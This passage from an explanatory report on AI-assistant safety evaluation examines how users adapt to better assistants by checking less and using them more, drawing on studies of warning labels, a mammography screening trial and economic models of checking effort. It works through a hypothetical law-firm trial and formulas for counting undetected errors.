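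These results also show how a fix can remove many errors but prevent little harm. In the bottom row, the assistant was wrong 48 times, and physicians gave up a right answer 17 times. If a fix eliminated all 25 errors without apparent support, the number of errors would fall by 52%. But physicians would still be expected to give up 15 right answers, so harm would fall by only 12%.

### Prompts during a conversation

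Warnings can appear when a problem arises instead of staying on screen all the time. In *Safety Nudges*, Elangovan, Wedgwood and colleagues (2026) tested a browser extension that sends each exchange with ChatGPT or Claude to another AI model for review. If that model flags a possible problem, such as an invented fact, overconfidence or flattery, a coloured label appears below the answer, and the user can click the label for an explanation.

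Forty-five frequent chatbot users installed the extension for two weeks. It recorded problems without showing them in the first week, then displayed labels in the second. It flagged about 44% of answers in the second week, mostly for minor concerns. Users rated some of the labels, and called about a third of those unhelpful. False alarms on that scale could lead people to ignore the labels, although most users said the labels weren't disruptive.

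Afterwards, 44 of the 45 users agreed that the tool had made them more aware of potential harms, but their behaviour changed much less. They asked for a source, checked a claim or challenged the chatbot after 8.7% of flagged answers when the labels were hidden and 10.8% when they were visible, but the difference was not statistically significant. They also reported doing slightly less of all five kinds of follow-up and checking in the second week, though only the fall in seeking alternative viewpoints was statistically significant. The conversation logs would not have shown whether someone checked an answer on another website. The study also had no comparison group, and users were paid to rate the labels, so they probably read them more carefully than most people would.

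Some users relied on the extension to do the checking. They described it as a safety net, and one felt more comfortable trusting answers it hadn't flagged. Such users could accept more errors than they would without the extension. Suppose an assistant makes 20 errors, and a user who checks every answer catches ten. The extension flags 12 of the 20. If the user now checks only flagged answers and still catches half of the errors in them, they will catch six and accept 14 instead of ten. The user has adapted to the extension, much as the Tesla drivers learned to satisfy reminders without watching the road.

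Two to three weeks after the study, 26 users said they were checking more than before it, 17 about the same and two less. This suggests that some of the awareness lasted after the labels were gone, but the data are self-reported. They also don't show whether users would have kept reading the labels for months. There is reason to expect that users wouldn't have, because Anthropic's testers refused far fewer dangerous commands after approving 50 or more requests.

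### Answering first or waiting

The most demanding countermeasures make people think before they can use the assistant's answer. Users may have to write down their own answer first, wait a few seconds, or work out the conclusion from hints. According to Bo and colleagues, research on older AI systems found that such obstacles can make people engage more with a task.

Their own version left the answer unstated, so in the jar task people had to finish the calculation to learn the number the AI was recommending. The share of unhelpful advice they ignored rose from 15% to 43%, but the share of helpful advice they used fell from 91% to 67%. (Any movement towards the recommended number counts as using the advice.) Relative to the time they had spent on their first answer, they also took nearly twice as long over the advice as people who saw the plain version. Some may have decided that the advice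 wasn't worth the effort.

People who answer before seeing the AI's opinion may still give up a right answer, as physicians did in 17 cases. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomised trial by Everett and colleagues in which doctors made better diagnoses with the AI than with conventional resources, whether they saw its opinion before or after giving their own. This doesn't show which order helps doctors catch more of the AI's mistakes.

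Answering first also uses up much of the time an assistant saves. It may be worthwhile for a difficult diagnosis, but few people would draft every email themselves before asking for help. If an employer required it, staff in a hurry could type anything into the first box to get to the assistant's answer.

### Teaching users or reducing errors

Some researchers think that users can learn to rely on assistants selectively, and several results support this. People spotted more errors when they knew where an AI tended to fail. Money and immediate feedback made Shaw and Nave's participants reject more wrong answers without rejecting more right ones. Many people say they already check selectively. Warren and colleagues surveyed 1,000 American AI users, and only 39 said they never checked answers, while 14 said they always did. On this view, users mainly need better information about where to look.

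Others argue that vigilance doesn't last, so developers should reduce errors or restrict what people can use an assistant for. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Even very experienced radiologists rated only 46% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was wrong, compared with 82% when it was right. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 20% and 80%. The radiologists may have relaxed after the ten correct suggestions, or they may have been willing to defer from the start.

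Ibrahim and colleagues point out that people have limited time and attention, and may accept a model's output when a task demands more than they can give. They argue that measuring and reducing over-reliance should be central to developing and releasing language models. Organisations can also base answers on verified documents or have someone review answers before users see them. They have a legal reason to do so, because a tribunal held Air Canada responsible for misleading information from its chatbot even though the correct information was elsewhere on its website. But restricting an assistant can backfire if users turn to a less reliable one.

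A better model isn't enough by itself, however. Blanchard and colleagues describe a study in which members of the public used leading models to identify medical conditions. These participants did worse than the models did alone, and no better than people using their ordinary resources.

Whether training users or fixing the assistant works better depends partly on how many errors users already catch. If a careless user catches two of an assistant's ten errors, training that doubled the share they caught would still let six through. Halving the errors would let through at most five, even if the user stopped checking, so fixing the assistant is better if the amount of use stays the same. Careful users have more checking to give up, so developers who improve an assistant also need to give them a reason to keep checking, such as by telling them specifically where errors remain.

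## Designing the evaluation and calculating the net effect

To find out whether a fix has made an assistant safer, a developer has to study its users as well as the assistant. Suppose a law firm uses an assistant to answer its lawyers' research questions, and wants to know how much safer its work will be with a new version that makes half as many errors.

### The procedure

The firm should first identify the harm and who suffers it. A lawyer who spots a false statement of law loses a few minutes, but if the statement reaches a court, a client may lose the case. If the firm only asked its lawyers how the new version affects them, it would hear about the lost minutes and miss most of the harm to clients. It therefore decides to count false statements that reach a court or a client.

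The next step is to estimate the expected effect, which is the change in harm if lawyers behaved as before. Experts mark both versions' answers to the same real questions, then estimate how many errors would get past the lawyers at their present level of care. The error rate isn't enough for this, because some errors are easier to notice than others. Suppose the old version makes 100 errors. Sixty are invented cases, which lawyers always catch, and 40 are real cases that don't support the point, which lawyers always miss. If the new version invents only ten cases but still makes the other 40 errors, it makes half as many errors, but 40 still get through. The share that lawyers miss rises from 40% to 80%, even though they are as careful as before.

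The firm then assigns lawyers at random to the old or the new version and lets them get used to it, much as the Munich researchers did with taxi drivers and antilock brakes. Each lawyer has to keep the same version for all questions, because a lawyer who switched between the two would form one set of habits for both. Lawyers in the same office also talk to each other, so assigning whole offices is better if the firm has enough of them. The firm could also tell only half of the lawyers with the new version that it has improved, which would separate the effect of the announcement from what lawyers learn for themselves.

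During the trial, the firm records how often lawyers use the assistant, which tasks they give it, how they check its answers and how many errors they miss. Software can log use, tasks and some of the checking. To find the missed errors, independent experts have to examine a random sample of finished work without knowing which version the lawyer used. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in missed errors from 4% of answers to 3%, they would need to examine about 5,300 answers from each group, and more if some lawyers are much more careful than others.

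Towards the end, the researchers can plant the same errors in both groups' answers and correct any that the lawyers miss before the work leaves the firm. Because both groups see the same errors, a clear difference in how many they catch must come from the lawyers, not from the kinds of errors they saw.

The trial should last until the lawyers' behaviour settles. This may take months, because lawyers who check only a few answers a week will seldom find an error. If the share of errors that lawyers miss is still rising from month to month, any value of f is provisional.

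Finally, the firm needs to know how lawyers would have done without any assistant, which requires a group that works without one. Taking the assistant away from its users for a week would be easier, but they may have lost some skill while using it. Suppose lawyers used to make undetected errors in 5% of tasks, and a year later they make them in 3% with the assistant and 8% without it. In the one-week test, the assistant would appear to prevent five errors in every 100 tasks, but it prevents only two compared with never having had it.

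*Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (Aouad, Lykouris and Zhong, 2026) describes a randomised trial in which programmers learned a new software library with or without AI. Those with AI were not significantly more productive, and they scored 17% lower on a later test of their understanding. The paper also cites an argument that standard estimates overstate AI's net effect on productivity because they don't fully account for lost skill and what people stop learning from each other.

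### How each kind of study goes wrong

A laboratory test with planted errors is the quickest way to measure what share of errors people miss. But the researchers choose the tasks, so the test can't show whether people would use a better assistant for more things. People may also behave differently when they know someone is watching. *User Responses to Changes in Traffic Systems* describes observers who rode in long-haul trucks and counted 11 near-accidents in the first hour of driving but only one in the ninth, although tired drivers should do worse. Evans suggested that drivers may be more alert than usual when they know someone is observing them.

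A randomised field trial like the law firm's captures every kind of adaptation, including those nobody thought to measure, because they all affect the number of errors in finished work. The results can still mislead if people in one group use the other group's version, or if careful users drop out of one group more than the other. The firm should therefore compare everyone it assigned to each version, including those who stopped using it. Serious harm may also be too rare to measure. If one undetected error in 1,000 loses a case, the firm will never see enough lost cases to compare the two versions, so it has to count undetected errors and estimate how harmful they are.

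Developers who don't want to withhold an improvement for months can release it to groups of customers one at a time, in random order. Customers who are still waiting serve as the comparison, but only until the last group gets the new version, so a four-week release is too short to reveal habits that take six months to form. Developers may also be tempted to start with their most enthusiastic customers instead of choosing at random. Those customers differ from the rest in other ways, just as Nissans with partial automation tended to have better headlights.

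Usage logs cover the most people for the longest time, and they can show people moving on to more serious tasks, but not whether the finished work was right. They also include only what happens inside the product, so a lawyer who looks up a case in a library appears not to have checked it.

A developer can use one method to test another. For example, it could use a laboratory test to estimate the share of errors people miss and logs to estimate the number of uses, then predict how many errors an audit of finished work should find. If the audit finds far more, the people in the laboratory were probably more careful than real users.

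### A trial of radiologists with AI

A Swedish trial of breast screening measured the combined performance of people and machine better than most evaluations of AI have. The trial, reported in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026), randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard or AI-supported screening. In standard screening, two radiologists read each mammogram. In AI-supported screening, an AI system sent low-risk mammograms to one radiologist and high-risk ones to two, and highlighted suspicious areas for them.

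ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) reports that this arrangement reduced the radiologists' reading by 44% in an interim analysis. The trial therefore tested the AI together with a large cut in human checking, and not the AI alone.

| | Screening with AI | Standard screening |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
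| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Cancers found between screenings | 82 | 93 |
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The main outcome was the number of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening didn't find and that came to light before the next screening or within two years of the last one. The AI group had 12% fewer, but the difference was not statistically significant, and the true effect could be anything from 35% fewer to 18% more. Gommers and colleagues set out to show that screening with AI was no more than 20% worse, and the result narrowly met that standard. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* gives the difference as 0.21 per 1,000 women, or about one woman in 4,800. ecancer presents the 12% reduction as established, which the trial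 did not show.

The rise in the share of cancers found at screening was statistically significant, but it is harder to interpret. Radiologists with AI found 76 more cancers, yet there were only 11 fewer interval cancers. A later screening would probably have found some of the others, and some might never have caused harm. The AI group may also have had slightly more cancers by chance. Finding a harmless cancer raises the share found at screening without making anyone safer, but it doesn't reduce the number of interval cancers, so that number is the better measure of harm.

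Interval cancers also take much longer to measure than cancers found at screening. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an interim analysis of the first 80,033 women, in which radiologists found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.1 without. That analysis came out in 2023, but the results on interval cancers did not come out until January 2026. Interval cancers are also an imperfect count of mistakes, because radiologists could have spotted only an estimated 20 to 30% of them on the earlier mammogram. If that estimate is right, even perfect reading would have reduced them by less than a third.

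The trial doesn't provide a value for f, because it didn't estimate what the AI would have achieved if two radiologists had continued to read every mammogram. It randomised the women, not the radiologists. If the same radiologists read for both groups and got used to help, as the Polish endoscopists may have done, standard screening could have looked worse than it was before AI. The radiologists were moderately to highly experienced and used one AI system in one country, so results elsewhere may differ.

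### Counting undetected errors

Once the law firm has its measurements, it can combine them:

undetected errors = uses × error rate × share unnoticed

*Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) uses the same reasoning in an economic model, where finished work is wrong only if the AI makes an error and the person misses it.

Suppose lawyers ask the old version 1,000 questions a month, 10% of its answers are wrong, and lawyers miss 40% of the errors. Suppose also that the new version halves the error rate but makes the same mix of errors. The table shows what happens if lawyers carry on as before, if they check less, and if they also use the assistant more.

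| | Uses | Error rate | Share unnoticed | Undetected errors | Undetected errors per use | f |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old version | 1,000 | 10% | 40% | 40 | 4% | |
| New version, same behaviour | 1,000 | 5% | 40% | 20 | 2% | 0 |
| New version, less checking | 1,000 | 5% | 60% | 30 | 3% | −0.5 |
| New version, less checking and more use | 1,500 | 5% | 60% | 45 | 3% | −1.25 |

The expected effect is 20 fewer undetected errors. When users check less, the actual reduction is only ten. When they also use the assistant more, there are five more undetected errors than before. The developer could still truthfully say that undetected errors per use had fallen by a quarter.

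To find the break-even point, let E be the new error rate divided by the old one, U the new number of uses divided by the old, and M the new share unnoticed divided by the old. The fix multiplies undetected errors by U × M × E, so their number stays the same when

U × M = 1 / E

Here E is 0.5, so errors increase if U × M is more than 2. In the bottom row of the table, uses and the share unnoticed have both grown by half, and 1.5 × 1.5 is 2.25. At 1,500 uses, the firm would break even if lawyers missed 53% of the errors. If they missed 60%, it would break even at 1,333 uses. The same quantities give f directly:

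f = (1 − U × M × E) / (1 − E) − 1

The larger the fix, the more users would have to adapt to cancel its benefit. If the new version removed 90% of the errors, U × M would have to reach 10. Lawyers already missed 40% of the errors, so M can't exceed 2.5, the value at which they miss all of them. Use would therefore have to grow at least fourfold.

### Which tasks to count

The calculation so far includes only work that lawyers did with the assistant. But they may already have been doing the 500 added tasks without it, and making their own mistakes. Suppose 25 of those tasks (5%) used to contain undetected errors. Before the fix, the firm's work contained 65 errors, 40 from the assistant and 25 from unaided lawyers. It now contains 45. The total has fallen by 20, the same as if nobody had adapted, so f is 0.

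The net effect can be 0 even when users adapt, because the changes can cancel out. Here, lawyers checked the original 1,000 answers less carefully, which added ten errors. They also gave the assistant 500 tasks in which they used to make 25 errors. Only 15 errors now get through in those tasks, ten fewer than before.

The result depends on how well lawyers did those 500 tasks without the assistant:

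| Undetected errors in the 500 tasks before | Total before | Total after | f |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, because nobody did these tasks | 40 | 45 | −1.25 |
| 1% | 45 | 45 | −1 |
| 3% | 55 | 45 | −0.5 |
| 5% | 65 | 45 | 0 |
| 7% | 75 | 45 | 0.5 |

If lawyers working unaided made undetected errors in a fraction u of the 500 added tasks, the total before the fix was 40 + 500u. The firm breaks even when u is 1%, because that total is then also 45. If u is between 1% and 3%, the total falls after the fix, but giving the added tasks to the assistant still increases errors on those tasks, because lawyers miss an error in 3% of its answers, which is more than u.

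The same behaviour can therefore give an f of −0.5 per use, −1.25 for all errors made with the assistant, or 0 for all of the firm's work. Each value is correct for a different question. A developer comparing two versions of a product may want the errors per use. The firm's clients care about errors in all of its work, whether a person or the assistant made them. The effect on a court may be different again. If the extra tasks are filings that nobody would otherwise have written, there are no earlier errors to subtract, and the court receives more errors than before.

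In the dispute over risk homeostasis, Wilde asked whether road safety should mean fewer deaths or more travel for each death. He pointed out that nobody judges suicide prevention by the number of deaths per pistol. Safer roads may let people travel further at the same total risk, which would lower deaths per mile but not deaths per person.

The choice of denominator can even reverse a comparison. *User Responses to Changes in Traffic Systems* reports that when two small cars collide, each driver's risk of death or serious injury is 2.35 times what it would be if two large cars collided. Yet after adjusting for drivers' ages, collisions between small cars led to 30% fewer injuries and deaths per registered car, because they happened less often.

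Weighting errors by severity can make the choice of tasks matter even more. Suppose an error in the 500 added tasks does three times as much harm as one in the original 1,000. If the firm counts only work done with the assistant, harm rises from 40 units to 75, and f is −2.75. If it counts all of its work, harm falls from 115 units to 75, and f is 1. The firm should therefore apply the formula to each kind of task separately and multiply each result by the average harm of an error in that kind of task before adding up the results.

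### Estimates and models of effort

In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) measured how much less effort people make when they have AI help. They paid American adults to judge whether statements were true, sometimes showing them an AI's estimate of the probability. People could search the web in either case. Seeing the estimate reduced three measures of effort by 9 to 11%. People also spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI was certain it was true than when the AI was completely unsure. They still judged 72.3% of statements correctly with the AI, compared with 68.9% without it, so the AI's information improved accuracy by more than the reduced effort lowered it.

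Agarwal and colleagues also tried to predict, without running a new trial, how people would do with a different AI. They measure how often people are right at each level of confidence the AI shows, then recalculate the average for an AI that shows high confidence more or less often. Suppose people are right 60% of the time when the AI shows low confidence and 80% of the time when it shows high confidence. If the old version shows high confidence in half of cases, people will be right 70% of the time overall. If the new version shows high confidence in 80% of cases, they should be right 76% of the time.

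A second experiment tested five ways of sharing the work between people and AI, and each result was within 1.6 percentage points of the prediction. But small errors in two results can add up to a large error in the difference between them. Based on the first experiment, the predicted gain in people's accuracy from seeing the AI's estimate was 6.2 points, but the actual gain was 3.5. The method also assumes that people react to a given level of confidence in the same way however often they see it. That may not hold after people have used a better assistant for months, and many assistants don't show reliable confidence levels.

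Economic models can help explain why people check less. In Yin and colleagues' model, an employer pays for correct work but can't see how carefully workers check it. Suppose checking an answer takes a worker ten cents' worth of effort and catches every error. If the AI is wrong 10% of the time, checking corrects one answer in ten, so the employer has to pay $1 per correct answer to make checking worthwhile. If the AI is wrong 1% of the time, the employer has to pay $10 per correct answer, and almost every answer is correct. Yin and colleagues prove that any payment scheme based only on observed accuracy becomes unaffordable as errors become rarer.

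Their solution is to plant errors. If the employer plants them in 5% of tasks and pays $2 for each one a worker corrects, a check earns ten cents on average no matter how good the AI is. This works only if workers can't tell planted errors from real ones. In an evaluation, telling people about planted errors and paying them to find the errors may create the care that the evaluators want to measure.

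In the model by Aouad and colleagues, a more capable AI can reduce output even if it fails no more often. People decide how hard to work before they know whether the AI will succeed. If it becomes more helpful when it works, they put in less effort, so they have done less of the work themselves when it fails. Under some conditions, the output lost when the AI fails is greater than the output gained when it works. In this model, a better AI never reduces output if it never fails and people's skills stay the same.

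In other models, users can change their behavior suddenly. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) assumes that workers choose between doing a task themselves, giving it to an AI and checking the answer, and giving it to an AI without checking. A small improvement in the AI can tip a worker from doing everything by hand to delegating without checking, and people who are bad at checking may then do worse work. When the model includes a penalty that rises with delegation, workers switch gradually instead. Nobody has shown which version describes real users better, so an evaluator shouldn't assume that a fix twice as large will cause twice as much adaptation.

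### When users gain and safety doesn't

People may be better off with an improved assistant even if it makes their work no safer. *Does AI Help or Harm?* (Chen, Lin and Huang, 2026) gives an example of a doctor deciding whether to treat patients. Of every ten patients, one is severely ill and gains three points from treatment, three are at low risk and gain one, and six have a condition that makes them lose three points if treated. Without AI, the doctor orders tests, and the resulting decisions are worth an average of 0.36 points per patient. Subtracting 0.24 for the tests leaves 0.12.

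Now an AI identifies every severely ill patient without error, and the doctor treats them. Treatment would harm two-thirds of the others, so the doctor treats none of them and stops ordering tests. The decisions are now worth 0.30 points, with no testing costs. The doctor gains overall, but the decisions are 17.6% worse because low-risk patients no longer get treatment that would have helped them. This AI would pass an evaluation that subtracted the cost of testing but fail one that measured only patient outcomes.

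Chen and colleagues also prove that, in their model, advice can't make decisions worse if there are only two possibilities, such as a reference being real or invented. But they assume that a conclusive check takes less effort when the user is already nearly sure. Looking up a reference takes about the same time however sure the user is, so users may still stop doing it and let more errors through. The model also leaves out people who misjudge how reliable the AI is. Chen and colleagues recommend that audits record follow-up tests, searches and checks as well as final decisions.

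Huang and colleagues illustrated how an evaluator could fit their model to data, using records of one clinician reading 38 chest X-rays. The clinician got 17 completely right alone and 15 with an AI's help, but took 32% less time per case with the AI. The AI got 14 right by itself. The two-case difference in the clinician's results could easily be chance. If it were real, using the AI would have saved the clinician time but exposed patients to more errors.

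Assistants can also reach people who would otherwise have had no help. Suppose the law firm's 500 added tasks are letters for tenants who couldn't have afforded a lawyer. Fifteen of the letters will contain undetected errors, but the firm may still have done the tenants a great deal of good overall. It should report the errors, the time saved and the number of people helped separately, so that readers can weigh them for themselves.

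### Judging a claim that an assistant has become safer

Someone who reads a developer's or researcher's claim can ask these questions:

- Did the study include users? If it tested only the assistant, it can support an estimate of the expected effect at most.
- Whose harm did it count? Time lost by users is easy to measure, but clients, patients and readers may bear most of the harm.
- Which errors disappeared? Removing errors that users already caught prevents little harm.
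- Who decided which users got the new version? If they chose it themselves, they may have been different from the start.
- How long did users have it, and was their behaviour still changing at the end?
- Did anyone look for errors in finished work? Corrections and complaints reveal only the errors that somebody noticed.
- Is the result per use or in total? A lower rate per use can hide a higher total if people use the assistant more.
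- How did people do the added tasks before, and how often did they get them wrong?
- How uncertain is the result? A difference that isn't statistically significant may be chance, but a small study that finds no difference may have missed a real one.
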